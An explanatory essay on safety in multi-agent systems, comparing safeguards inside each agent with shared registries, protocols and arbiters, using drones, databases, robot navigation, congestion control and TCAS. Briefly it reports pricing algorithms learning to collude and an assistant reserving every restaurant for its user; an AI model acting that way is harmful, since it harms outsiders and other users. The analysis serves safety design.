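# Safety among many AI agents: inside each agent or in shared coordination layers

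## What a conflict between agents is and where a safeguard can sit

A multi-agent system is a group of agents that act in the same environment and can affect one another. An agent is anything that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal, such as the flight software of a drone or a language model connected to tools that let it edit files and place orders. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Developers mostly build and test AI agents one at a time, but an agent that behaves well in such a test can still do harm because another agent is using the same street, file or market at the same time. A safeguard against such harm can sit inside each agent, as a rule it follows or a motive it has, or outside the agents, in a system that several of them share. Aviation engineers and database designers faced that choice long before language-model agents existed.

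### Two drones and a database

Suppose two delivery drones are crossing a city at the same height, one flying north and the other east, and their current routes will bring them to the same street corner at the same moment. Neither drone is faulty, and each would reach its customer without trouble if it were flying alone.

Suppose two software agents work on the same warehouse database, which shows 10 units of an item in stock. One agent is processing a sale of 3 units and the other a return of 5, and both read the record while it still shows 10. The first agent writes 7. The second adds 5 to the 10 it read and writes 15. The correct figure is 12, but the record no longer reflects the sale, even though each agent did its own sum correctly.

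Both pairs of agents are in conflict before anything has gone wrong. A conflict is a situation in which the agents' present plans, if carried out, would break a safety condition. If nobody resolves it in time and the agents do break the condition, the conflict has become an intrusion. (Usage varies: *Comparing the Performance of Traffic Coordination Methods for Advanced Aerial Mobility* (2021) has a "potential conflict" turn into an "actual conflict", or loss of separation, when the vehicles keep to their trajectories.)

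The safety condition for the drones is a minimum distance. *Metropolis II*, a simulation of drone traffic over Vienna by Veytia, Badea and colleagues, sets it at 32 metres horizontally and 25 feet (7.6 metres) vertically. If two drones cross at right angles, both flying at 20 knots, one of the simulation's two cruising speeds, one has to reach the corner about four and a half seconds after the other to keep 32 metres between them. Either drone can be the one that arrives later, but if both slow down by the same amount, they still meet at the corner, only a little later.

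A conflict is a forecast, so it can be wrong. Veytia and colleagues' method extends each drone's current motion in a straight line for ten seconds, about 100 metres of flight at 20 knots, and counts a conflict if the lines bring two drones too close. A drone that is about to turn can therefore trigger a false alarm. Errors in the measured positions also make detection less reliable, so *Uncertainty Quantification on State-Based Conflict Detection and Resolution Algorithms* (2025) treats detection as probabilistic. Such errors matter more for drones because their typical separations are 50 to 200 metres, compared with about 5 nautical miles for crewed aircraft.

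The database needs a different kind of condition because two edits have no distance between them. The usual one is serializability, which requires the result to match what the agents would have produced by working one after another, in some order. *CoAgent* (2026), a paper on agents that run at the same time, treats this as the ideal. The sale and the return give 12 in either order, so a result of 15 violates the condition. Database engineers call this error a lost update. *S-Bus* (2026) defines the underlying race as two agents reading the same version of a record and both committing changes prepared for that version, without the second agent rereading the record after the first commits.

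Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that language models make such races more likely because they can reason for seconds or minutes before a tool call that takes milliseconds to write to a file. Meanwhile, other agents may change what the first agent has read. This can cause a conflict even if no agent overwrites another's work. In one of their examples, a coding agent writes a program that calls a function in a shared file while another agent renames the function, so the finished program calls it by a name that no longer exists.

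### Why agents fail to sort it out

Colliding plans are common, and agents often untangle them. When they fail to, the cause may lie in what the agents are trying to achieve. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, divide failures on that basis into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. (They treat failures that come from plain incompetence or from security holes separately.)

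Miscoordination happens when agents have the same aim but choose incompatible actions. Hammond and colleagues demonstrated this in a driving experiment. They trained one language model on the American convention of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle and another on an Indian convention of yielding to the left, then put both in the same traffic scenes. The specialised models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. Forty simulations is a small number, but the gap is large, and it came from teaching each model a rule that works among drivers who share it.

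Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" only for agents with different aims. They define it as any outcome that could be improved for some agent without making another worse off, in a setting where the agents' goals partly overlap and partly diverge. Examples include wars, lawsuits and the exhaustion of a fishery. The definition given above is broader and covers any plans that would jointly break a safety condition, whatever the agents' aims. The two warehouse agents serve one employer and share the goal of a correct stock figure, so they are in conflict under the broader definition, but Hammond and colleagues would call the case miscoordination. "Opposed interests" would be a less confusing name for their category.

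The distinction affects what will help. Agents with identical aims that can talk to each other can coordinate easily, because one can announce what it will do and the rest can adapt, and nobody gains by lying. If the two drones belong to rival companies and each minute of delay costs money, an announcement is less reliable, because either company might programme its drone to report every parcel as urgent. Making each agent more faithful to its principal does not remove the problem, since the principals disagree. Hammond and colleagues give the example of an AI assistant that does just what its user wants by reserving a table at every restaurant in town so that the user can decide later. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as models become more capable, but warn that failures caused by diverging aims may get worse.

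Collusion is cooperation that harms outsiders. The standard case is pricing software that learns to keep prices high without being instructed to. After German petrol stations began adopting such software in 2017, margins rose by more than a quarter where two stations competed. A safeguard that checks only whether agents' plans interfere with each other will miss collusion, because the plans are compatible. It will detect collusion only if its safety condition includes the interests of outsiders.

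### Four jobs

To prevent an intrusion, a safeguard has to detect the conflict, determine which agent gives way, carry out that decision, and deal with agents that do not comply. Different parties can do these jobs.

In the drone example, a drone can detect the conflict with its own camera or radio, or a ground service that holds every flight plan can detect it for them. The choice of what to do can come from a right-of-way rule stored in both drones, an exchange of messages between them, or a controller who orders one to slow down. The drone usually carries out the choice because it has the motors, though a ground station could take over the controls. If a drone ignores all this, the other drones can steer around it, an authority can fine its operator, or a launch site can refuse it take-off. A safeguard can also combine these options. For example, a ground service might only send a warning,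 after which the drones apply their own right-of-way rule and the city fines whoever broke it. Whether that safeguard is inside or outside the agents depends on which job is meant.

The three designs that Veytia and colleagues compared illustrate this. In the centralised design, a single authority plans every flight in position, height and time before take-off, and the drones only have to follow the plan. The hybrid design keeps central planning but lets each drone manoeuvre in flight when the plan has missed something. In the decentralised design, the drones separate themselves in flight, but a central entity still watches traffic over the streets and raises the "cost" of crowded routes, which each drone may take into account or ignore. The simulations of all three designs also included rogue aircraft that followed no traffic rules and did not react to other aircraft. These are non-participants,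 meaning agents that act in the shared space without following its rules or using its shared layer. The simulation kept their number constant, so no design could remove them.

The hybrid design does some of the jobs twice. Planning-stage separation (strategic deconfliction in aviation) removes conflicts from the plans before any agent acts, and in-action separation (tactical separation in aviation) resolves conflicts while the agents are acting. In U-space, the European framework for drone traffic, the in-flight layer is meant to resolve conflicts that remain after pre-flight planning.

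In the warehouse, too, preventing, detecting and repairing conflicts can happen in different places. Assigning each agent its own records in advance separates the work at the planning stage. *CoAgent* lists this among current practices, along with running the agents one at a time or giving each a private copy and merging the copies at the end. If a conflict arises during the work, the database is well placed to detect it because every write goes through it. But the agent may be better placed to repair it. When two transactions conflict, an ordinary database makes one of them start again from nothing, whereas a language model that is told what changed can often adjust its work and keep most of it.

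### Names for the designs

An agent-side safeguard is a rule, skill or motive inside each agent that makes it avoid conflicts. In its pure form it covers all four jobs, although an agent can deal with a non-participant only by keeping out of the way or refusing to cooperate. A shared layer is a system outside the agents that several of them use to avoid or settle conflicts, and it comes in several forms.

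A registry is a shared record of which agents exist, who answers for them or what they plan to do. It helps agents sense conflicts and helps trace whoever misbehaved, but someone else must choose which agent gives way. A protocol is an agreed set of messages and responses that agents use to coordinate. It lets them sense conflicts by telling each other their plans, and it can set rules for choosing who gives way. An arbiter is a party outside the agents, such as air traffic control, whose decision settles a conflict between them. Real systems often combine these, as does the proposal by Alan Chan and colleagues for shared infrastructure for AI agents.

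| Design | Sensing the conflict | Choosing who gives way | Carrying out the choice | Dealing with non-compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-side safeguard | Each agent, from what it can observe | Each agent, by its own rule or motive | Each agent | Avoid the offender or refuse to deal with it |
| Registry | Supplies plans and identities | Left to others | Left to the agents | Shows who answers for the offender |
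| Protocol | Agents inform each other | Agreed messages and responses | Left to the agents | Little, unless another system backs it |
| Arbiter | Its own sensors or a registry | The arbiter | Usually the agents | Depends on the powers it holds |

### Blocking an action or punishing it

The two ways to deal with non-compliance are hard enforcement, which makes a forbidden action impossible, and sanctions, which penalize the action after it happens.

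In the warehouse, hard enforcement can be a lock that stops one agent from writing to a record while the other holds it. Or the database can give each record a version number and reject any write that an agent prepared for an older version, so the 15 is never written. Yang and colleagues note that when the agents are language models, a lock can keep the other agents waiting through minutes of reasoning, while a rejection at the end discards that reasoning. They conclude that neither method is better in general. A system that used sanctions instead would let the wrong figure through, then suspend the agent or charge its principal after the stock count revealed the error.

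Sanctions have sustained many human commons, but they don't fit software agents well. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report prepared for the Australian government, observes that dismissal and legal liability do not deter an agent, and that an agent's identity may be short-lived. An offender can come back under a new name. A fine can still reach the agent's principal if a record connects the two. Hard enforcement does not depend on fear of punishment, but it covers only what someone has managed to express as a check. A format check, for example, would not catch two firms' agents filling in a "deadline" field correctly but meaning different things by it.

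Hard enforcement can also sit inside an individual agent. If an operator leaves the payment tool out of an agent's software, the agent cannot make payments, whatever its model outputs, whereas an agent that has the tool and is only instructed not to pay could still do so.

### The case for each side

The argument for agent-side safeguards is that the agent is always present when the conflict happens. A drone that can see and avoid other aircraft doesn't need a radio link, membership of a scheme or cooperation from the other side, so it has at least a chance of avoiding an unregistered aircraft that no arbiter can command. An agent can also react to unplanned events, such as a gust of wind or a closed street. It keeps working when a central service goes down, whereas one fault in a shared layer that every agent relies on can disable several safeguards at once, which is called common-cause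 failure. On the open internet, there may be no authority to run such a layer. Agents are also improving. Some developers already build systems in which language models settle their differences by conversation, and a model with a real disposition to cooperate could do so in situations that the rules didn't anticipate. Hammond and colleagues cite experiments in which simple learning agents cooperated better after their designers gave them an aversion to unequal outcomes.

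The argument for a shared layer is that a single agent cannot see or manage some conflicts. Reid and colleagues point out that individually safe agents do not necessarily make a safe system, and often no agent can see the whole system. Restraint may also not last under competition, since an organisation whose agents limit their use of a common resource loses out to others whose agents do not. Ten agents form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950. If each pair independently has a one in a thousand chance of conflict, the chance of at least one conflict rises from about 4 per cent to over 99 per cent. Better models do not reduce the number of pairs, and an agent's own judgement can fail in any conflict. Yang and colleagues add that nobody can audit coordination that exists only in a model's weights, and that prompts telling agents to watch out for one another give "limited and brittle guarantees".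 They cite a coding system, CAID, that scored 63.3 per cent when its agents worked in isolated copies and a merge step checked the results. With a shared workspace it scored 55.5 per cent, below the 57.2 per cent of a single agent.

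## Safeguards carried by each agent

Robots, internet computers and, in simulation, airliners can avoid interfering with one another without a central coordinator if each follows a suitable rule. Designers have proved that some of these rules prevent all collisions. But every such proof relies on an assumption about what the other agents will do, and that assumption is usually the weakest part of the proof.

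### Laws fixed in advance

In the early 1990s a project at Stanford planned to fill a new building with about a hundred mobile robots, which members of the department would program individually. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, considered how robots like these could share a floor. A single programmer for all the robots would have to revise the software whenever one joined or left. Resolving clashes as they arose could overwhelm a central supervisor with requests, or leave the robots negotiating at every step. Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed forbidding some actions in advance to prevent most clashes. For example, if all robots keep to the right of a path, no two will meet head-on.

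They call such a set of restrictions a social law. Each restriction forbids an action in any state where a given condition holds. A law against all movement would prevent every collision, so a good law has to do more than keep agents safe. The designer therefore picks out "focal" states, which an agent may need to start from or reach. A law is useful if, for any two focal states, an agent has a lawful plan that is certain to take it from one to the other, whatever the other agents lawfully do. A stricter law makes the other agents more predictable but leaves each agent fewer moves of its own.

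Suppose robots that cannot sense one another share a four-by-four grid. Shoham and Tennenholtz's first traffic law makes every robot move one square at each clock tick, along a single loop that visits all sixteen squares. The loop runs right along the bottom row, up the right-hand edge, left along the top row, and then back and forth through the remaining squares to the start. Because the robots all move together, the spacing between them never changes, so robots that start on different squares never share one. The law is useful because every robot eventually reaches every square, but it is very slow. A robot in the bottom left corner needs 15 moves to reach the square directly above it.

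Robots that can see the neighbouring squares can do much better. The second law lays a coarser grid of one-way streets over the floor, alternating in direction. The first robot to reach a junction goes first, and more elaborate rules govern movement in the blocks between the streets. On a large grid with n squares to a side and no more than roughly √n robots, a trip that would take t moves on an empty floor takes at most about t + 2n. A trip of length n therefore takes up to about three times as long as it would on an empty floor. If the robots can start from rest easily, a simpler version of the law cuts the delay further, and Shoham and Tennenholtz remark that good acceleration may help more than a sophisticated messaging scheme.

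The rules are elaborate because the obvious ones fail. For example, if every robot must give way to the robot on its right, four robots that reach a crossing together from four sides will all wait forever, because each has another on its right.

Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that the general problem of having a computer find a useful law is NP-complete. Checking a proposed law is easy, but no known method finds one quickly in every case, and the search can become impractical as the number of possible states grows. This matters less than it would for an agent planning its next move, because the designer searches only once, before the agents start work, though a designer whose agents keep changing may have to repeat the search. Some special cases are also quick to solve, such as agents whose state splits into separate parts (position, orientation, arm) that each depend on only a few laws.

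All these results assume that every agent obeys. Shoham and Tennenholtz ask how vulnerable such a society would be to rogue agents and leave the question open.

### Splitting the swerve

Van den Berg, Lin and Manocha's *Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles for Real-Time Multi-Agent Navigation* presents a navigation rule for robots crossing an open floor, which lacks the one-way lanes that suit a warehouse. The robots don't need to exchange messages, because each only has to sense the position, velocity and shape of the others.

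The rule fixes a flaw in an older method based on "velocity obstacles". For robot A, the velocity obstacle of robot B is the set of all velocities that would eventually make A collide with B if B kept its current velocity. Robot A picks the velocity outside that set that is closest to the one that leads to its goal. This works well when B moves without reacting to A, but if B is another robot running the same method, the two start to swerve back and forth.

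Suppose the robots are approaching head-on, and their sideways velocities must differ by 0.4 metres per second for them to pass safely. Each assumes that the other will go straight on, so each veers to its own right at 0.4, and the difference is 0.8, twice what they need. At the next step, each robot observes the other veering and calculates that it can safely go straight again. Both straighten up, which puts them back on a collision course, and the cycle repeats.

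In van den Berg and colleagues' version, a robot chooses the average of its current velocity and one outside the other robot's velocity obstacle. If A's current velocity is v, the rule excludes a new velocity v′ whenever 2v′ − v falls inside B's velocity obstacle. Each robot now veers at 0.2, so together they produce the 0.4 they need. The wobble disappears because the rule still excludes the old straight course after the robots veer, so neither returns to it.

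The proof that this prevents collisions requires both robots to pass on the same side. They will do so if each picks the permitted velocity closest to its current one, because the smallest change for A is then the mirror image of the smallest change for B. The robots need not share the change equally, so one can take 30 per cent as long as the other takes 70.

In a simulation, twelve robots spaced around a circle all had to cross to the opposite side. Their paths were chaotic under the older method but smooth and free of collisions under the new one. Van den Berg and colleagues also ran the new method with a thousand agents in real time. In dense crowds, the excluded velocities can cover every velocity a robot is physically able to reach. The robot may then pick an excluded velocity, at a penalty that rises as the predicted collision gets nearer. A hundred simulated agents still moved through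 narrow passages safely this way, but the proof no longer covers a robot that has had to pick an excluded velocity.

A robot also has to know which moving objects will do their share of the avoiding. In another simulation, agents crossed a street with a moving car on it, and the program assumed the car would not react, so the agents did all the avoiding. If a robot wrongly expects the car to do half, it moves sideways at 0.2, which is 0.2 too slow, and it must make up the difference in later steps with less room. Later refinements, such as the one in *The Hybrid Reciprocal Velocity Obstacle* by Snape, van den Berg and colleagues, still rely on the other robots sensing and reacting.

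### Congestion control

Congestion control, the most widely used agent-side safeguard, was developed after a network breakdown. In October 1986, the data rate between the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, about 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. Jacobson (1988), in *Congestion Avoidance and Control*, traced the collapse to the behaviour of the sending computers.

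Computers send data in small packets, which pass through shared machines called gateways. When packets arrive faster than a gateway can forward them, they wait in a queue, and when the queue is full the gateway discards the rest. To make delivery reliable, a sender that receives no acknowledgement in time sends the packet again. This rule is sensible for one computer on a quiet network, but on a busy network, senders with badly set timers also resend packets that are still waiting in a queue, and the duplicates make the queue longer.

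Jacobson and Mike Karels changed the software in the senders and left the gateways alone. They improved the timers, made new connections start by sending slowly, and limited how many packets each sender could have in transit. The sender treats a missing packet as a sign of congestion and halves its limit. Otherwise it raises the limit by about one packet per round trip. It cuts the limit sharply because queues grow exponentially once a network is overloaded, and raises it gradually because a network is easy to saturate and takes a long time to recover.

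To test congestion avoidance, Jacobson had four pairs of machines each send a megabyte over one shared link. Without it, about 4,000 of the 11,000 packets were repeats, and roughly a quarter of the link's capacity was wasted. With it, 89 of 8,281 packets were repeats, and that wasted capacity was recovered.

The rule also pushes senders towards equal shares, although none of them knows how many others there are. If two flows of 60 and 40 fill a link with a capacity of 100, both halve, to 30 and 20, which leaves 50 units free. They then grow at the same rate, gaining 25 each, until they fill the link again at 55 and 45. The gap has shrunk from 20 to 10, and it halves again with every cycle. If the second flow never halves, the first drops to 30 while the second stays at 40, and they divide the 30 free units equally, reaching 45 and 55.

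| Link is full for the | Both flows halve | Only the first flow halves |
|---|---|---|
| first time | 60 and 40 | 60 and 40 |
| second time | 55 and 45 | 45 and 55 |
| third time | 52.5 and 47.5 | 33.75 and 66.25 |
| fourth time | 51.25 and 48.75 | about 25 and 75 |

The obedient flow loses a quarter of its rate in each cycle, and the other flow takes what it gives up.

The example assumes that both flows react to a full link at the same moment and then grow at the same speed. Real senders do not always do this. In Jacobson's test, two transfers ran at 8 kilobytes per second and two at 4.5, because some receiving computers had older software that acknowledged packets late and in batches. Jacobson accepted that senders can keep total traffic within capacity but cannot guarantee that each gets a fair share, because only the gateways, where the flows meet, have enough information to ensure fairness.

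### The end-to-end argument

Putting the fix in the senders suited an existing view of network design. A few years earlier, Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) had argued in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* that many functions belong in the programs at the two ends of a connection rather than in the network between them. If their argument also holds for safety, it is a strong reason to put safeguards inside agents.

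The main example in "End-to-End Arguments in System Design" is moving a file from one computer to another. The file can be damaged on either disk, in memory, by the software that copies it, or on the network, and either machine can crash partway through. A perfectly reliable network would remove only one of these dangers. It is better for the receiving program to read the finished file back from its disk, calculate a checksum (a short number derived from the contents) and return it to the sender, which resends the file if the checksum doesn't match its own. At MIT, gateways checked packets on each hop between them, but not while the data sat in a gateway's memory. One faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes and corrupted some of an operating system's source files. Their owners had to repair them by comparing them with old listings.

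The end-to-end argument assumes that only the ends have the knowledge to do the job completely. This holds for a file, because the ends have everything needed to check the result, but it is only half true for safety between agents. A database can make two stock updates take turns, but only the agent that made the sale, or its principal, can tell whether it was for 3 units or 30. Other safeguards depend on information that no end has. A limit on total traffic, for example, depends on how full the link is, and no sender can tell. Similarly, no drone can tell where all the others are going.

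Saltzer and colleagues also assume, mostly without saying so, that the endpoints have an incentive to do the job. A corrupted file harms the program that receives it, so that program has a reason to check. A computer that doesn't slow down when the network is congested gets its own data through, and the harm falls on other users. In *A critical review of “End-to-end arguments in system design”*, Moors argues that the deciding question is who is responsible for a function and whom they can trust to perform it. By that test, he thinks congestion control is badly placed in the senders, and he calls it naive to expect altruism from them on a commercial internet. Saltzer and colleagues recognize a version of this problem in encryption. They would leave the protection of a message to the applications that exchange it, but they accept that a network may also encrypt all traffic, in case a misbehaving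 user or program tries to leak something.

The checksum finds the error after it has happened, which is good enough because the sender can transmit the file again. Checking afterward also works for a database edit that someone can undo, but not for a collision between two drones.

Saltzer and colleagues conclude from these premises that, since the ends must do the job anyway, a partial version inside the network is worth having only for performance. If a network loses one message in a hundred, a file of a hundred messages arrives intact only about 37 per cent of the time, so a little more reliability in the network prevents many retries. The analogy with safety fails here because the retries produce the same correct file in the end, so a better network only gets it there with fewer of them. A planning service that removes nine in ten drone conflicts before take-off leaves fewer chances for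 a crash, which is the outcome that safety measures are meant to prevent.

Applied to AI agents, the end-to-end argument supports the claim that a shared layer cannot ensure safety by itself and that agents need their own safeguards, but not the stronger claim that those safeguards are enough. Its originators, Reed, Saltzer and Clark, never treated it as an absolute rule. In *Active Networking and End-To-End Arguments*, they later described such arguments as a way to organise design choices, not settle them.

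### Free flight

Keeping airliners apart is a harder test than transferring files because a collision can't be undone. In the late 1990s, the Dutch National Aerospace Laboratory worked with NASA and the Dutch civil aviation authority to study a proposal to make flight crews, rather than ground controllers, responsible for separating aircraft. Under "free flight", each aircraft would choose its own route and height and keep its own distance from the others. *Free Flight with Airborne Separation Assurance* (Hoekstra, 2002) describes the design and the simulations.

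Each aircraft broadcasts its position and velocity. A system on board projects every aircraft's current motion five minutes ahead, alerts the crew if another aircraft will come within 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically, and then advises a manoeuvre. If two aircraft at the same height will pass 3 miles apart in five minutes, the system finds the shortest way out of the other aircraft's 5-mile zone, which is 2 miles directly away from that aircraft's predicted position. To cover 2 miles in five minutes, the aircraft needs an extra 24 knots in that direction.

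Van den Berg's robots each make half of the change, but here each aircraft calculates the full change, as if the other were going to hold its course. The other aircraft runs the same calculation, and its way out points in the opposite direction. Usually, therefore, both start to move, the conflict disappears early, and neither has to finish the manoeuvre. If only one of them reacts, its manoeuvre is still enough. (When two aircraft are exactly head-on, there is no shortest way out, so a tie-breaking rule turns both to the right.)

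Conflicts were surprisingly rare in the simulations. With direct routes and the traffic density of Western Europe's upper airspace at the time, an aircraft met about one an hour. To give airline pilots more conflicts to resolve in the flight simulator, the researchers tripled the density and then tripled the conflict rate again, to about nine an hour. Sheppard, who covered the trials for FlightGlobal, reported that most crew members accepted the concept and said their workload had not changed. Hoekstra concluded that free flight could handle much denser traffic than central control. That evidence comes from simulations run by the people who designed the concept, and controllers on the ground still separate airliners.

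The pilots also exposed a weakness in the forecast, which assumed straight flight. An aircraft that turned or levelled off could set off an alert with little time left, and crews radioed each other to ask what they intended. Hoekstra chose a simpler remedy than having every aircraft broadcast its flight plan. A new display marked the headings, speeds and climb rates that would lead to a conflict, and a new rule forbade any manoeuvre that would create one within the five minutes. The rule is a social law in Shoham and Tennenholtz's sense, because it limits each crew's freedom so that the others can rely on what they see.

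*iFly in BlueSky* (van Baardwijk, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft, compared the straight-line method in simulation with one in which aircraft share their intended routes. Sharing routes led to far fewer conflicts and losses of separation at all three traffic densities. When separation did fail, the aircraft came closer together than they did under the straight-line method. The simulated aircraft all flew at the same height and always had up-to-date information about the others, conditions that favor route sharing more than real ones would.

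### From safe agents to a safe whole

On the looped grid, the whole system is safe if every robot follows the loop, and the proof takes two lines. But a robot that follows the loop among robots that move at will can be hit at any moment. An agent's rule nearly always guarantees only that the agent will avoid collisions if the others behave in a certain way. To prove that the whole system is safe, one also has to show that the others' rules make them behave that way, and that the rules together cover everything the safety condition mentions.

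Two agents can each follow a sound rule and still collide because the rules differ, as when one keeps left and the other keeps right. Hammond and colleagues' driving models, trained on opposite conventions for emergency vehicles, failed in this way. Publishing one rule for everyone works well where somebody has the authority to do so, but a common rulebook is already something outside the agents, even if their designers consult it only once. Where nobody can impose one, an agent can follow a rule that depends less on what the other agent does, as in free flight, where each aircraft plans as though the other will take no evasive action. This protects against an aircraft that fails to react, but not against one whose different rule turns it the same way.

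Sometimes agents follow matching rules but lack the information they need, as with the turning aircraft. In wireless networks, interference often causes packet loss, which a sender following Jacobson's rule treats as congestion, so it slows down unnecessarily. Designers can supply better information, such as broadcast routes or a second warning signal. Systems Approach's *How Congestion Control Saved the Internet* describes how some later senders watch for growing delays, which appear before any packet is lost. Designers can also forbid sudden moves, as Hoekstra did. These broadcasts and restrictions help only with agents that take part.

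A deadlock meets the safety condition because nobody collides, but nothing gets done, as with the four robots at the crossing. Van den Berg and colleagues' robots can also get stuck inside a U-shaped obstacle, because each keeps heading for a goal on the far side of the wall. This is a nuisance for a warehouse robot but dangerous for a drone with a draining battery. Shoham and Tennenholtz count a law as useful only if it keeps every goal within reach, and van den Berg and colleagues suggest giving the robots a road map that leads around the trap. Both solutions depend on a designer who foresees the trap or can search for a law that rules it out, and that search problem is NP-complete.

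A limit on a total is a different problem, because agents can exceed it without any two of them being in conflict. Suppose a river can spare 100 units of water a day, and thirty farms have irrigation agents that each take no more than 4. Together they can take 120, though no single agent takes enough to do harm. A fixed quota of 3.3 units per agent would prevent this, but someone would have to keep count of the farms, and water would go unused whenever some of them were idle. Alternatively, the agents could infer the total from a signal, as internet senders do. Those senders find the limit by exceeding it and lose a few packets each time, which is acceptable for a network link but not for a limit that nobody may cross even once. The aviation designs don't rely on the aircraft alone to limit total traffic. Free flight keeps a ground service to ensure that traffic never exceeds what the airspace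 and runways can take, and even Veytia and colleagues' decentralised design relies on a central entity to discourage crowding.

Finally, an agent may do better by breaking the rule. The flow that never halves ends up with three quarters of the link. Tennenholtz (1998) acknowledges that the theory of social laws had assumed obedience, and that when each agent has a different designer, some laws may be irrational to follow. The cautious planning in free flight could even make cheating more attractive. Since every crew prepares to do all the avoiding, a crew that never yields gets a straight route and leaves the whole detour to the other aircraft. If both crews reason this way, neither yields. Designers can respond by giving agents a motive to cooperate as well as a rule, or by making cheating pointless. Jacobson expected improved gateways to make cheating pointless on the internet by discarding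 most of the packets from any computer that used more than its fair share, while computers that slowed down when asked would lose very few. That would move part of the safeguard from the senders to the gateways, which belong to the shared network.

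## Agents that coordinate directly: collision avoidance between aircraft

In free flight, each aircraft works out its own manoeuvre without consulting the other. Airliners already carry TCAS II (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), which adds a short exchange of radio messages between the aircraft so that if one climbs, the other descends. No controller or central computer takes part in the exchange. Air traffic controllers normally keep airliners apart, and TCAS II is a backup for when they fail to.

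Serious work on such systems began after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. *Introduction to TCAS II Version 7.1* (2011), a booklet by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, recounts that engineers first tried designs that needed no cooperation from the other aircraft. These proved impractical, partly because two aircraft need a dependable radio link to reliably choose compatible escape maneuvers. After another collision over Cerritos, California, in 1986, Congress made TCAS II compulsory, and since the end of 1993 airliners with more than 30 seats have had to carry it in US airspace.

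### From radio reply to advisory

Most aircraft carry a transponder, a radio that replies automatically to signals from ground radar. TCAS II sends similar signals, known as interrogations, to the transponders around it about once a second. The delay before a reply gives the other aircraft's distance, a directional antenna gives its rough bearing, and the reply usually contains its altitude. The TCAS computer compares successive replies to work out how quickly the two aircraft are converging.

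It then divides the distance by the closing speed to estimate the time to closest approach, called tau. Two airliners 12 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots have a tau of 48 seconds. Between 20,000 and 42,000 feet, TCAS issues a traffic advisory when tau falls below 48 seconds and a resolution advisory when it falls below 35, as long as the aircraft are also converging in height or already at similar heights. The thresholds are shorter near the ground, at 25 and 15 seconds just above 1,000 feet.

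Tau alone would miss an aircraft that approaches very slowly. At a closing speed of 20 knots, an aircraft only 0.2 nautical miles (370 metres) away still has a tau of 36 seconds. TCAS therefore also applies a fixed distance threshold, 1.1 nautical miles for a resolution advisory at cruising height.

In a traffic advisory, an automated voice calls "Traffic, traffic" to warn the pilots, who look for the other aircraft and prepare to act. They may not leave their assigned path because of this warning alone. A resolution advisory, such as "Climb, climb", instructs them to change or hold the aircraft's vertical speed. To select one, the computer projects a climb and a descent and compares how far apart the aircraft would be at closest approach. It assumes that the pilot will respond within five seconds and reach 1,500 feet per minute. With 35 seconds' warning, that leaves about 30 seconds of climbing,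 enough to gain roughly 700 feet. The target at most cruising heights is a gap of 600 feet, and the computer avoids taking the aircraft through the other's altitude if it can still achieve that gap.

### Agreeing who climbs

If each computer chose on its own, both aircraft could climb. So when one computer selects a climb, it transmits a message that restricts the other aircraft to a descent, and it repeats the message every second while the advisory lasts. Each computer checks for such a message before selecting a direction. If it has received one, it selects the opposite direction to the other aircraft and calculates only how strong the manoeuvre needs to be. Usually one aircraft detects the threat slightly before the other, so its computer chooses first.

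Occasionally both aircraft detect the conflict at the same moment and both select a climb. Each aircraft's transponder has a unique 24-bit address, and the aircraft with the higher address reverses its choice. The address is unrelated to which aircraft could descend more easily, but both computers can compare the two numbers immediately and get the same answer. The four robots that each gave way to the right got stuck because their rule did not distinguish between them.

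In TCAS II, each aircraft carries its own antennas, computer and pilots, who fly the manoeuvre. The shared part is a set of standards that engineers and regulators agreed on long before any particular encounter. These cover radio frequencies, message formats, addresses, the tie-break and the minimum performance of the threat-detection logic. TCAS II is thus a protocol without an arbiter, and it relies on an agent-side safeguard in each aircraft. Its capability depends on the other aircraft's equipment.

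| Equipment on the other aircraft | What TCAS II can issue |
|---|---|
| No working transponder | Nothing |
| Transponder that does not report altitude | Traffic advisory |
| Transponder that reports altitude | Traffic and resolution advisories |
| TCAS II | Traffic advisory and coordinated resolution advisories |

TCAS can therefore protect against some non-participants, but only if their transponders work. In 2006, a business jet whose transponder was inadvertently off collided with a Boeing 737 over Brazil. This was a common-cause failure, because the single fault disabled the jet's own TCAS and also prevented the Boeing's TCAS from detecting the jet.

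The interrogations also take up radio capacity shared with ground radar, and too many of them would interfere with the radar. Each TCAS unit broadcasts its presence every eight to ten seconds, counts the other units within about 30 nautical miles, and reduces its own transmissions as their number rises. This direct count means the units don't have to infer congestion, as Jacobson's internet senders did from lost packets.

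### Überlingen

Late in the evening of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner bound for Barcelona and a Boeing 757 freighter bound for Brussels were both flying at 36,000 feet near Lake Constance, on the German-Swiss border. One controller in Zürich was responsible for both. The aircraft collided over the town of Überlingen, killing all 69 people on the Tupolev and both people on the Boeing, according to the FAA's lessons-learned page, *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*.

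The German accident investigators reconstructed the last minute in the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

| Time (UTC) | Seconds to collision | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | 50 | Both crews receive a traffic advisory. |
| 21:34:49 | 43 | The controller orders the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet because of crossing traffic. |
| 21:34:56 | 36 | The Tupolev begins to descend. Its TCAS issues "climb" and the Boeing's issues "descend". |
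| 21:34:58 | 34 | The Boeing's captain disconnects the autopilot and begins to descend. |
| 21:34:59 | 33 | A copilot on the Tupolev points out the climb advisory. The commander answers that the controller is guiding them down. |
| 21:35:03 | 29 | The controller repeats the order, and the Tupolev's crew acknowledge it. |
| 21:35:10 | 22 | The Boeing's TCAS issues "increase descent". |
| 21:35:19 | 13 | The Boeing's crew report a TCAS descent by radio. |
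| 21:35:24 | 8 | The Tupolev's TCAS issues "increase climb". |
| 21:35:32 | 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. |

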